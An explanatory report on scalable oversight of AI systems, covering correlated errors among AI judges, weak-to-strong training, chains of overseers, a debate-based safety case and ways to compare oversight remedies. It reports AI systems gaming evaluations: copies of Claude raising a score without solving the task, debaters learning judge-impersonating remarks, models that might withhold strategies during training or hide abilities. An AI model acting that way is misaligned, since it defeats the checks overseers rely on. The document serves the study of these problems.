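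Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models, using a measure that corrects for how often two accurate models agree because both are right. They also found that AI judges favour models that make mistakes similar to their own. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was right more often on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%).

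More judges therefore add less than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of r, they carry about as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

independent judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, this is about 2.2. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only about 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were right in 91% of cases, whereas nine independent judges of this quality would almost never be unanimously wrong. Some of these errors may be defensible readings, because Kohli counted as correct whatever most of 100 people had chosen.

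*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) examined newer models as judges picking the better of two responses. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. If their errors were independent, two of these judges would both be wrong in about 0.6% of cases. They were both wrong in about 5%, or 7.7 times as often. The last column of the table applies the measured correlations to the two imaginary checks above.

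| Judges compared | Correlation of errors | Faults that pass both checks if each misses 30% |
|---|---|---|
| A leading model and a small open model (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.07 | 10.5% |
| Small open models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.20 | 13.2% |
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 17.2% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 20.8% |

The overlap may be even larger in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Asking three models for the ministry's forecast may therefore be little better than asking one.

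Disagreement between judges is a useful warning of errors, but not of errors they share. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that all the judges may respond to the same misleading feature. They then agree with one another, so nothing looks wrong.

### Finding checks that differ

One option, from the first row of the table, is to use a weaker but different check. Suppose the ministry replaces one of its two checks with one that misses 45% of faults instead of 30%. If this lowers the correlation from 0.56 to 0.07, the share of faults that pass both checks falls from 20.8% to 15.1%. The weaker check may also raise more false alarms, so the change isn't automatically an improvement. When Hossain and colleagues added five small models to six leading ones, the amount of independent evidence roughly doubled. But the majority vote of all 11 was right 91.5% of the time, compared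 with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

A majority vote also discards correct answers that only a minority of models give. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. Some of those answers will have been lucky guesses, but a model that was not guessing could cite the article of law that settles the question. It could do so in a debate or as a critic, and the judge would then need one objection that holds up instead of eight votes. This is a reason to expect more from combining different remedies than from enlarging the panel, though the study did not test such a combination.

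People are the most obvious choice for a check that makes different mistakes from a model's, but this advantage may not last, because people have less to add as models learn more. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed earlier experiments that seemed to show simple oversight methods working, and concluded that the human judges had probably contributed knowledge the models lacked.

Combining remedies can also make the checks more alike. In the study by Shi and colleagues, raters caught fewer of Gemini's mistakes when Gemini had split up the questions and partly answered them. The ministry could reduce this effect by having its programmer test the code before reading the models' assessments of it.

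### Joining other remedies to weak-to-strong training

Goel and colleagues also studied how differences between models affect weak-to-strong training. They paired small supervisors, already trained on a task, with larger students that had not been, and averaged the results over 12 pairs and 15 language tasks:

| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Weak supervisor | 79.2% |
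| Student trained on the supervisor's labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on correct labels | 86.3% |
| Estimated ceiling if the student used everything either model knew | 89.2% |

Students gained more on tasks where their mistakes differed from the supervisor's. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after adjusting for differences in accuracy. The smaller correlation is still evidence that difference matters, but it doesn't prove that making two models less alike would increase the gain.

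Goel and colleagues tested whether the supervisor's labels do more than bring out what the student already knows. They looked at the questions that the supervisor got right but a student trained on correct labels got wrong. Students trained on the supervisor's labels got 42% of these right, so they had also learned something new from the supervisor. A supervisor with different knowledge can therefore be useful even if it knows less overall.

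Debate could improve the labels before training starts. In a method from *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024), two models take opposing sides on an answer to a science question and revise their explanations over several rounds. A weak model reads both final explanations and labels the answer, and a strong model trains on the labels. This can help only if the weak model judges better after reading the debate, but the weakest judge in the 2024 tests by Kenton and colleagues judged worse.

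*EnsemW2S* (2025) uses several weak supervisors instead of one. The method adds them in turn and gives more weight to examples that the earlier ones got wrong, which directly encourages the supervisors to fail on different cases. It then combines their answers in a weighted vote. The paper proves that an upper limit on the group's error on its training data falls exponentially with the number of supervisors, as long as each new one keeps its weighted error below a threshold. But finding the earlier supervisors' mistakes requires correct answers to the training examples, and none exist for the judgements that the ministry finds hardest.

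Adding a remedy also helps only if there are errors left for it to correct. In the debate training by Kenton and colleagues, the solver's reply helped the weakened judge, but in preliminary tests it did not help the ordinary judge, whose verdicts stayed reliable without it.

### Chains of overseers

Developers can also combine overseers in sequence. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of an even stronger one. Christiano's argument for small steps relies on a chain like this. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates how often such a chain would succeed.

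They used Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the overseer has a rating of G and the overseen model a rating of H, the overseer's expected chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

Equal ratings give each side a 50% chance, and an overseer 400 points behind wins about 9% of the time.

Engels and colleagues had AI models play four oversight games: debate, the party game Mafia, a search for hidden functions in code, and a simulation in which a company tries to keep control of its AI. They gave each model two ratings per game, one as overseer and one as the overseen model. They then estimated how these ratings change with general ability, which they measured by each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers.

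Splitting a large gap into smaller steps makes each step easier, but the chain holds only if every step succeeds. Suppose that each additional point of general ability adds one point to both ratings in a game, and that an overseer has a head start of A points over an equally capable opponent. If n equal steps cover a total gap of D points, the chance that the whole chain holds is

[1 / (1 + 10^((D/n − A)/400))]ⁿ.

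| Number of steps | Gap of 1,200 points, head start of 600 | Gap of 400 points, no head start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 9% |
| 2 | 25% | 6% |
| 4 | 52% | 2% |
| 7 | 57% | 0.2% |

A chain of oversight steps can greatly increase an overseer's chances of success if the game already favours overseers. Otherwise, adding steps only adds opportunities to fail.

For a system 400 points above the first trusted overseer, Engels and colleagues estimated that the best chain would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in the code search and 9.4% in the company simulation. The rates fall further for stronger systems. Debate's rate is close to chance, since a judge who tosses a coin wins half of all debates, whereas random play almost never wins the other games. More hopefully, debate judges improved with general ability while the debaters' ratings stayed about the same. Developers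 could look for oversight tasks like this, in which greater ability helps the overseer more than the system it oversees.

The researchers calculated these rates from single games, without running any chains, and treated the steps as independent. If steps tend to succeed or fail together, the whole chain succeeds more often than calculated. If an overseer can win its game and still pass small flaws to the next generation, the true rate is lower. The games were also far simpler than real oversight, so the figures are more useful for comparing types of task than for predicting what would happen at a company.

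### The mistakes that people share

Every combination described so far ultimately depends on human judgement, either directly or through a model that has learned from it. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes oversight methods as reducing harder problems to easier ones that people can judge reliably. If people consistently get some of the easier problems wrong, every remedy that uses their answers has the same weakness.

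Suppose each check misses 30% of faults because people always accept the same 10% of faults and miss some of the others at random. Two checks together then miss 14.4%, three miss 11.0%, and adding more can't bring the figure below 10%. If everyone at the ministry thinks of a transfer as a new admission, the transfer error belongs to that 10%. The programmer will see a count of two and call it correct, even if the opponent points to the right line of code and the critic proposes the right test.

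Bowkis and colleagues add that AI may make mistakes unlike those human reviewers have learned to expect. For example, an AI doing research might give a test file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. A human researcher is unlikely to do this, so a reviewer may not think to look for it, even though the mistake is easy to correct once someone notices it.

### A safety case built on debate

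A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Buhl and colleagues at UK AISI (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outlined one for an AI that does research inside an AI company. The AI works in a datacentre with no outside connection for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and then returns a research paper, after which the staff reset the datacentre. The argument has four main claims:

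1. Training has brought the models close to the best possible play in a debate game.
2. Models that play this well give wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. That share stays small while the AI is in use, because debates continue to judge its work and it continues to train on the results.
4. Mistakes at that rate cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

Debate supports the first two claims, but the argument also depends on other safeguards. Continued training deals with changes in the AI's behaviour after initial training, and the isolated datacentre limits the harm from mistakes that go undetected in debate. The paper must also pass several debates before anyone uses it.

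The fourth claim depends on whether mistakes occur together. Suppose serious harm requires ten mistakes in one run, and the AI takes 1,000 actions per run with an error rate of 0.1%. If mistakes are independent, ten or more will occur in only about one run in ten million. If instead one run in 1,000 is bad from start to finish and the others are perfect, the error rate is the same, but serious harm is roughly 10,000 times as likely. Resetting the datacentre helps keep mistakes from building up between runs, but not within one.

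Buhl and colleagues do not think that current techniques can make this a strong argument. They identify these gaps, among others:

- A model might avoid trying certain strategies during training so that training cannot reinforce them. Nobody yet knows how to rule this out.
- Ordinary training may not reach the level of play that the theory requires.
- Useful answers need stable arguments, and the sketch offers no evidence that the relevant questions have them.
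- Human answers must be good enough, which they expect to be one of the hardest parts.
- The argument covers only settings where a few mistakes do little damage.
- It is unclear how far honest answers ensure that an AI also acts as its developers intend.

A commenter raised the sceptic's objection about the first gap, arguing that a complete solution "contains most of the difficulty of the overall alignment problem" because it would amount to making an AI share any knowledge that people can verify. The sketch's reply is that this problem is better defined than detecting hidden motives, since researchers only need to show that the model has not passed up much reward. The commenter agreed that partial solutions seem feasible at some levels of capability. The remaining disagreement is mainly about much more capable systems, for which the sketch does not claim that its approach would work.

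The sketch requires limits on two kinds of error involving human answers. People must not be wrong too often in the same direction, and the model that stands in for them during training must imitate them accurately. Developers could compare people's judgements with known answers in mathematics, but people may make different mistakes on research questions without known answers. No one knows how small these errors would need to be.

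### Tolerating some human error

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes the weaker assumption that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, though nobody knows which ones. Bob, who argues against Alice, may pick a class of up to ε of all questions and replace people's answers to them. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that would survive that many errors, whichever questions they affected.

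Suppose 0.5% of questions concern transfers between hospitals and ε is 1%. An opponent who realises that officials misunderstand transfers can overrule their answers to every such question, and the figure of 4,200 is no longer supported. But the opponent can also overrule correct answers, so even an honest Alice needs a conclusion that does not depend on any particular 1% of questions. As with stable decompositions, the protocol excludes some true claims to avoid accepting false ones.

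The share of errors depends on which questions one counts. People might be wrong about 0.5% of the questions they ordinarily face, but a debate about the ministry's report consists almost entirely of questions about transfers. Irving considered saving a copy of Bob that decides which answers to overrule, and testing it on ordinary questions to check that it does not overrule too many. But that copy would have to think through a great deal in advance, and he did not know how to avoid this.

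Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about decision theory and AI risk, asked how anyone could measure ε on questions without known answers. Irving replied that larger and more expert teams with more time can sometimes provide better answers for comparison. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the system stops making progress on the work they want, then lower it a little. Irving conceded that this "isn't amazing", since it sets ε by what keeps the system useful and not by what is safe. Another commenter, RogerDearnaley, thought that any single error rate was too crude, because tired people make mostly random mistakes while manipulated people make predictable ones.

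In the discussion of the safety case, Dai objected more broadly that judges may face kinds of questions in debates that nobody has considered before. People deal with such questions through philosophical reasoning, which is slow and can lead them to accept bad ideas that they later find hard to give up. Irving suggested expressing parts of a subject formally so that the debate depends on fewer human answers. Dai replied that there is no quick way to become confident that a formalisation is right. His examples were decision theory, the study of rational choice, and Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction, where formal proposals had looked good at first but turned out to be flawed.

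Irving compared such theories to Newtonian physics, which is wrong at extremes but reliable within the range where physicists have tested it. A debate might show that a question lies outside a theory's tested range, even if no human knows the better theory. The system would then decline to answer. In the ministry's case, a debate might show that the available studies provide no reliable evidence about the countryside, leaving the ministry with a sound estimate for cities only. Irving thought people could manage with this limit unless competition between AIs required perfect solutions. Dai doubted that anyone could draw the boundary, because we can see that these theories fail on some questions but cannot formally describe where they hold.

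A third participant in the discussion denied that philosophy is a special case. Some questions have a true answer that takes a lot of work to find, and these will probably come up in technical subjects sooner than in philosophy. Other questions have no true answer and require people to decide what they value. The safety case excludes questions of value, so it avoids that part of Dai's objection, but new technical questions remain.

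### What developers use now

In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues wrote that they knew of no documented production use of these protocols at leading AI companies. They were reviewing earlier research and did not survey the companies, which may use methods they have not described publicly.

Developers do use AI criticism in training. DeepSeek's proof-writing model, for example, learned from a critic's scores. Bowkis and colleagues name AI self-critique, alongside human feedback, as a likely reason that models already do well at tasks such as writing, where people can recognise good work. They doubt that the same training will work where human judgement is consistently wrong. Developers probably use critics more than debate because a critic fits easily into existing training. It can supply a score or a single comment, whereas a debate requires an opponent that developers have to keep from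 learning to win with spurious objections.

AI models also review much of the work inside these companies. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, who posts under the name roon, as writing that there is "really no choice" but to ask another copy of the company's Astra model to read the first copy's output. The researcher added that people were still reading the code about one model generation earlier. A second copy is cheap to run and can catch careless slips, but it is likely to miss the same problems the first copy missed. Hossain and colleagues trained two judges from the same small model, changing only the random starting point of the training. The two judges' errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

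## How to show that one remedy is strictly better than another

One remedy dominates another if it does at least as well in every condition compared and better in at least one. A condition here is a combination of task, capability gap and judge. If a(c) and b(c) are the judge's accuracy with remedies A and B in condition c, then A dominates B when

a(c) ≥ b(c) for every c, and a(c) > b(c) for at least one c.

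One remedy can have a higher average accuracy than another without being strictly better. Suppose judges using remedy A are right 90% of the time about code and 50% of the time about forecasts, while judges using remedy B are right 68% of the time about both. A has the higher average, 70% against 68%, but on forecasts it is no better than tossing a coin. A ministry that wants to forecast whether city results will hold in the countryside would do better with B.

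Dominance is also much easier to refute than to establish, because one clear exception refutes it. Establishing it takes good evidence in every condition, and even then the result holds only for the conditions tested.

### What to hold equal and what to vary

A fair comparison holds four things equal:

- Human time. This includes the hours people spend splitting the question and confirming the split, as well as the judge's own reading.
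- AI computation. One method for weak-to-strong training, described below, trains 16 copies of the strong model and combines their answers. A rival that trains one copy should get the same budget.
- Information given to the judge. If only one remedy lets the judge see quotations from a hidden text, the quotations may explain the whole difference, as in many debate studies.
- The effort that models put into winning a wrong verdict. A remedy tested with a helpful assistant will look better than one tested with a model that does its best to mislead.

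Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) point out in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* that debate gives one side a reason to present the best case for a wrong answer, so even a normally helpful model puts the judge through a demanding test. A score from such a debate is therefore not comparable with a score from a friendly chat.

The remedies also have to be compared on the same questions. If one remedy runs out of time on the hardest questions and the researchers drop those, its score goes up even though the remedy is no better. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* avoids this by comparing formats only on questions that all of them completed.

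A comparison of remedies should vary the type of task, the capability gap and the judge, and it should vary each one separately, which is harder. The same paper used different models for code and puzzles, and the puzzles were much more difficult. The researchers therefore can't fully separate the critic's advantage over the judge from more general differences in ability.

The range of capability gaps tested also matters. Engels and colleagues model skill at an oversight game as a line that is flat at first, rises with general ability and then flattens again. The player is too weak to play at all on the first flat stretch and has nothing left to learn on the last. If experimenters test two remedies only with very weak judges, or only with excellent ones, the remedies will look equally good even if one is far better with judges in between. The effect of ability can also depend on the questions.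 In the debates that Engels and colleagues ran, more capable judges did better on three sets of questions, but ability made little difference on a fourth, BoolQ.

### When extra evidence can only help

Statisticians have a stricter notion of "better" that covers every possible decision, so nobody has to choose which ones to test. David Blackwell developed it in *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), building on earlier work by Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman. An "experiment" here is any source of evidence that gives signals with probabilities that depend on what is true. One source is more informative than another if a person who has it can always do at least as well as someone who has the other, whatever the decision and however bad each mistake would be.

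Blackwell's theorem says that one source is better for every decision exactly when the other can be produced from it by adding noise. In 1951, Blackwell proved that adding noise never makes a source more useful, and proved the converse for cases with two possible truths. Sherman and Stein extended the converse to any source with a finite number of possible signals, and Blackwell's *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) removed that restriction.

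Suppose a critic correctly classifies 90% of sound reports and 90% of flawed ones. If we reverse one in eight of its verdicts at random, the results are right 0.9 × 7/8 + 0.1 × 1/8 = 80% of the time. A second critic that correctly classifies 80% of each kind of report is therefore equivalent to a noisy copy of the first, and there is no reason to choose it over the first if both require the same resources.

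Most pairs are harder to rank. Suppose a strict critic rejects 95% of flawed reports but also 40% of sound ones, and a lenient critic rejects 60% of flawed reports and 5% of sound ones. If half of all reports are flawed, both critics are right 77.5% of the time. Adding noise to either one cannot produce the other, so neither is better for every decision. The ministry should prefer the strict critic if accepting a flawed report does more harm than rejecting a sound one, and the lenient critic if it does less.

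Blackwell notes that when there are only two possible truths, the comparison depends only on the two kinds of error. Whatever share of sound reports the ministry is willing to reject, the better source must let it catch at least as many flawed ones. A single accuracy figure can't show this because it combines the two error rates. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* gives both. In the three successful pairs of models, judges approved wrong solutions less often after a debate than after a consultancy, by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, and rejected correct solutions about as often. This is better evidence than a higher overall score, because judges who had only become stricter would also have rejected more correct solutions.

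The theorem also implies that free extra evidence never hurts an ideal judge. A judge who has both the answer and a critique can ignore the critique, and discarding evidence is an extreme way of adding noise to it. Blackwell also proved that a better source stays better when the judge combines it with independent evidence. The evidence must be independent because a less accurate critic can be more useful if it makes different mistakes from the judge's other sources.

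### Why real judges can do worse with more

Unlike an ideal judge, real judges don't know exactly how often each source gives each signal, don't always draw exactly the right conclusion, and need time and effort to read.

Reading takes time that the judge could have spent on checking. Suppose a programmer has 30 minutes to examine the ministry's code. Testing for all 30 minutes would reveal the transfer error 60% of the time, and testing for ten minutes would reveal it 25% of the time. Reading a long exchange between two models takes 20 minutes and reveals the error 30% of the time. If reading and testing succeed independently, a programmer who reads the exchange and then tests for ten minutes finds the error 1 − 0.75 × 0.7 = 47.5% of the time. The programmer would have done better to test for all 30 minutes, even though the exchange contained useful evidence.

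Judges may also stop checking even when they have the time. As described earlier, some AI judges checked much less themselves once they saw a critique. Argument can also mislead people. Bowman and colleagues cite research in which explanations raised people's trust in an AI more than was warranted, which made the person and AI perform worse as a team. Teams also did worse when the AI gave its answer before the person had tried the problem.

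Showing that a remedy's transcripts contain more evidence does not prove that the remedy is better. The same transcript can help one judge and harm another, and the only way to find out which it does is to test it with the judges who will use it.

### Comparing assisted non-experts with experts

All such tests need a way to know the right verdict. Ajeya Cotra proposed one, called sandwiching, in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). Researchers choose a task at which a model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another. They then look for ways to help the less capable group reach the judgements that the more capable group would have made. Cotra stressed that the experts and their data must stay out of training completely, because the experiment is meant to imitate a situation in which there are no better experts to ask.

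Bowman and colleagues describe this as two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts work with the model until they are convinced it does the task well. In the outer loop, the experts examine the result, and the researchers revise the method and try again. The aim is a method so reliable that the inner loop succeeds on the first attempt, without the experts.

Their own experiment tested the simplest possible remedy, a conversation with a chatbot. People answered multiple-choice questions from specialist exams, or had five minutes to answer questions about a 5,000-word story, which is too little time to read it.

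| Accuracy | Specialist exams | Story with five-minute limit |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best result | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with model, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, from published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Each person using the model closed about 55% of the gap to the experts on the exams and 63% on the stories. They also did better than the model alone, so they weren't simply copying its answers.

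There are several reasons to be cautious about these results. Each task had only five participants, and the researchers left out one person from each group who did extremely well without help. This was reasonable, because someone who scores 89% alone doesn't represent a judge who needs help, but it also removed the people the model was least likely to help. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, which no real overseer would, although their accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second half of the work. When the group's vote carried the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time on the exams and 88% on the stories.

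The two tasks are also hard for different reasons. Participants lack the knowledge to answer the exam questions, but they lack only time on the stories, since almost any of them could have answered with half an hour to read. A remedy that does well on tasks like the stories may do little for an epidemiologist who can't read code.

Sandwiching is still in use. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies it to people with no programming experience who tell a model what software they want. The model writes a detailed specification, and the researchers ask how close the non-experts come to what expert supervision would achieve.

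The method only works when there are experts who are better than the model. For a model that outperforms everyone, Cotra suggested relying on techniques that had already worked in several subjects and for people at several levels of ability. She saw no particular reason why they should fail just as models went from slightly worse than the best people to slightly better. This is a reasonable guess about a small step, but it gives much less reason to expect the techniques to work on models that are far better than the best people.

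A commenter doubted that sandwiching would succeed even where experts exist. The commenter compared it to a problem people have faced for centuries, in which a business owner knows what a contract should achieve but not the law, and a lawyer knows the law but not what the owner wants. The commenter expected that an owner who is also a legal expert would usually get a much better contract. Cotra agreed that work that looks good but isn't is a major danger, but thought that attempts at sandwiching could help produce the ideas needed to deal with it.

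### Judge accuracy and the reward for telling the truth

Most debate experiments report how often the judge is right, but a judge can score well on this measure by believing whatever a usually truthful model says. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet could choose which answer to defend on school mathematics problems, and it chose the correct one more than 90% of the time. A judge who always believed it would be right just as often without providing any oversight.

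They propose to measure how much better a model does by arguing for the truth than by arguing for a falsehood. They run each question twice, once with the model defending the true answer and once with it defending the false one. If the judge gives the model's answer a probability of p₁ in the first case and p₀ in the second, the agent score difference is

log p₁ − log p₀.

If a judge believes a truthful model with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference between the natural logs of those probabilities is about 0.29. For a judge who believes everything, both probabilities are 1, so the difference is zero. Unlike judge accuracy, this measure doesn't depend on how often today's models choose to tell the truth.

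The researchers tried it on 100 school mathematics problems with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Some of the stronger models had a calculator, which the judge lacked. For these results, they replaced the logarithm with a squared-error score, which puts the difference on a scale from −2 to 2. When the difference is zero, a model scores as well by lying as by telling the truth.

| Method | Advantage of telling the truth |
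|---|---|
| Judge answers alone | 1.24 |
| Judge reads one argument | 1.23 |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 |
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 |

When the judge answers alone or hears both sides at once, this score equals 4p − 2, where p is the average probability that the judge gives to the right answer. So the judge's average was about 81% alone and 85% to 86% after the debates in which both sides spoke at once. Debate raised an already high average by about 4 to 5 percentage points.

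Consultancy did far worse than having no adviser at all, so the extra argument clearly did harm. The researchers suggest that the judge becomes easier to manipulate when it can ask the consultant follow-up questions. But they also gave consultants different instructions from the models that wrote a single argument. They told consultants that it did not matter whether their answer was correct, and told the other models to expect a reply from an opponent. Some of the difference between the two groups may come from how hard the models tried to deceive the judge, or how they went about it.

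This measure has gaps too. The lies came from models instructed to defend a wrong answer, and a model with its own reasons to deceive might lie better. The score also ignores how much human time and computation are required. Because it is an average, it can hide rare failures. If the truth has an advantage of 1.40 on 999 questions and lying has the largest possible advantage on the last, the average still rounds to 1.40. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that future work look at the worst cases, because a single piece of unsafe code could be enough for an AI to escape its developer's control.

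They also tried to predict what happens as models become more persuasive by comparing the advantage of truth across five versions of the stronger models. This advantage grew with persuasiveness in all four versions of debate. For consultancy, the slopes ranged from −7.2 to 6.8, which mainly shows that five points are weak evidence of a trend.

### The share of the gap recovered

Research on weak-to-strong training usually reports the share of the performance gap recovered. This share can mislead when the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling is small. If the supervisor scores 84% and the ceiling is 86%, a student model that scores 85% has recovered half the gap, but a chance difference of one point in its score would change that share to 0% or 100%.

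*Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) points out that the measure fails when the supervisor scores above the ceiling. With a supervisor at 88%, a ceiling of 86% and a student at 87%, the measure gives the student 50% even though it did worse than its supervisor. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) found that differences in the measure between weak supervisors were not informative, so it reported plain accuracy to give a more detailed picture.

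The share can also change greatly with the data. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), a strong model was trained on a weak model's labels for images unlike those the weak model had learned from. For 11 of 19 kinds of image corruption, the strong model ended up worse than its weak supervisor. A method that scores very well on familiar data might therefore fail on the unfamiliar work a developer needs it for.

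Burns and colleagues, who introduced the measure, also warned that their strong models had already read large amounts of human writing, including good human answers to similar questions. Bringing out knowledge that no person has ever written down may be much harder. During development, they repeatedly checked their methods against the correct answers, though they held out their largest model and about half of the language tasks until the end.

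In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 searched for better ways to train a strong model on a weak model's labels. The task was to predict which chat responses people prefer. Two human researchers had spent seven days on earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct labels. The nine copies recovered 97% after five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

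The best of the new methods recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on code. The second-best recovered 75% on mathematics and made results worse on code. Over these three tasks, the best method dominates the second-best. But when the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's own training system, accuracy rose by only half a point, which could be chance. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical account of the same experiment, Wen, Qiu and colleagues suspect that they hadn't found a good way to draw out the larger model's knowledge. Whatever the reason, the ranking on small models was a poor guide to the benefit on a large one.

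Some copies of Claude also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right and told the strong model to choose it, so the weak supervisor played no part. On code, one ran the programs to see which were correct. The researchers disqualified these entries. Limiting how often the copies could request a score helped only when the limit was very strict, such as about ten requests in hundreds of hours. Wen, Qiu and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is moving from having and testing ideas to designing good evaluations. A sceptic could fairly say that this only moves the difficulty, unless evaluations turn out to be easier to design than the methods were to find.

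### Two invented remedies

These invented numbers give the judge's accuracy with two remedies at three sizes of capability gap. Each verdict takes an hour of human time.

| Capability gap | Remedy A | Remedy B |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 70% | 74% |
| Medium | 64% | 66% |
| Large | 58% | 55% |
| Average | 64% | 65% |

B has the higher average, but the lines cross between the medium and the large gap, so neither remedy is strictly better. The averages also depend on how often each gap occurs. If half of the developer's work involves a large gap and the rest is evenly split between the other two, both remedies average 62.5%. If that half grows to a larger share as models improve, A will have the higher average.

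Suppose someone halves the human time B needs without changing its accuracy. At the large gap, the average time per correct verdict falls from 109 minutes to 55 with B and stays at 103 with A. B is now faster than A by this measure, but A's verdicts are still right 58% of the time and B's 55%, so the accuracy lines cross where they did before.

The developer could try to use the saved time to improve accuracy by asking for more verdicts. A second verdict doesn't help, because if a coin toss settles disagreements, the pair is right 55% of the time, the same as one judge alone. A majority of three independent judges is right 57.5% of the time and takes 90 minutes, which is slower and slightly less accurate than A. Passing 58% takes five judges and two and a half hours, and even five won't be enough if the judges make similar mistakes.

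At small and medium gaps, B is both faster and more accurate than A, so it dominates A. A developer who can tell how large the gap is could use B for small and medium gaps and A for large ones. This policy would score 74%, 66% and 58% respectively, so its accuracy dominates that of either remedy alone. But it also requires a reliable estimate of the gap, which may be hard to get for a model that hides its abilities.

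Showing that the lines really cross would take a lot of data. By the usual standards, a test should have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of reporting one that isn't there. If each remedy is tested on different questions, detecting the three differences in the table would take about 2,000, 8,900 and 4,300 verdicts per remedy. Using the same questions for both remedies would reduce these numbers, but an experiment with 100 questions is still very unlikely to show whether the lines cross.

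### Why fixed transcripts say little about training

The simplest way to compare remedies is to collect transcripts once and show them to judges. From this, the ministry can learn how much today's models would help a judge. It can learn much less about what happens when a developer trains a model on the judge's verdicts, because that training changes what the model writes. Blackwell's theorem has the same limitation, since it assumes that each source keeps producing signals with the same probabilities.

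Suppose a phrase always persuades the judge to accept a wrong answer, but only one transcript in 1,000 contains it. On fixed transcripts, the phrase can lower a remedy's accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points, which nobody would notice. But training rewards the model each time the phrase works, so the phrase may spread, as remarks impersonating the judge did in the experiment by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues. Two remedies that are equally accurate on fixed transcripts can therefore produce very different models when used in training.

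A remedy may also wrongly look useless because nobody has yet trained the models to play their parts. Bowman and colleagues note, for example, that instructing models to debate only approximates the full method, which trains the debaters to oppose each other.

A better test would train several copies of the same starting model with each remedy, because runs differ by chance, and give each remedy the same human time and computation. The researchers would score the models throughout training against correct answers that neither the judges nor the people designing the remedies had seen. They would then compare the remedies by accuracy at the end of training, not at its peak.

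### Results that would settle the question

These results would count as evidence that a remedy only relocates the difficulty:

- The judge saves time, but people spend as many hours meeting the new requirement, such as confirming that a split is complete.
- The improvement disappears when judges without the remedy get the same information and the same amount of AI computation.
- The judge does better on fixed transcripts, but the advantage is gone once models have trained against that judge.
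- Somebody proves that meeting the new requirement is as hard as answering the original question.

These would count as evidence of a net gain:

- With the four quantities held equal, judges are more accurate for several types of task and sizes of gap, even against models trained to win wrong verdicts.
- Judges are equally accurate in much less human time, and the extra computation is cheap enough that almost nobody would refuse the trade.
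- The advantage stays the same or grows as the capability gap widens.
- Somebody proves that the human work grows much more slowly than the task, under conditions that developers can check for the tasks they care about.

No result of the last kind can remove all human checking, because fragile arguments provably need a minimum amount of it when human judgement is treated as a black box.

No evidence yet shows that one remedy is strictly better than another for AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. In *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) compare debate, recursive reward modelling and models that score each step of a solution. They say that debate moves the work of evaluation to weighing rival arguments, recursive reward modelling moves it to other models, and step-by-step scoring moves it to supplying verdicts on individual steps. Results in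 mathematics favour scoring the steps, because each one has an answer that somebody can check. Open-ended work by agents often has no such answers, and Syed and colleagues consider it premature to rank the three methods for agents in real use.
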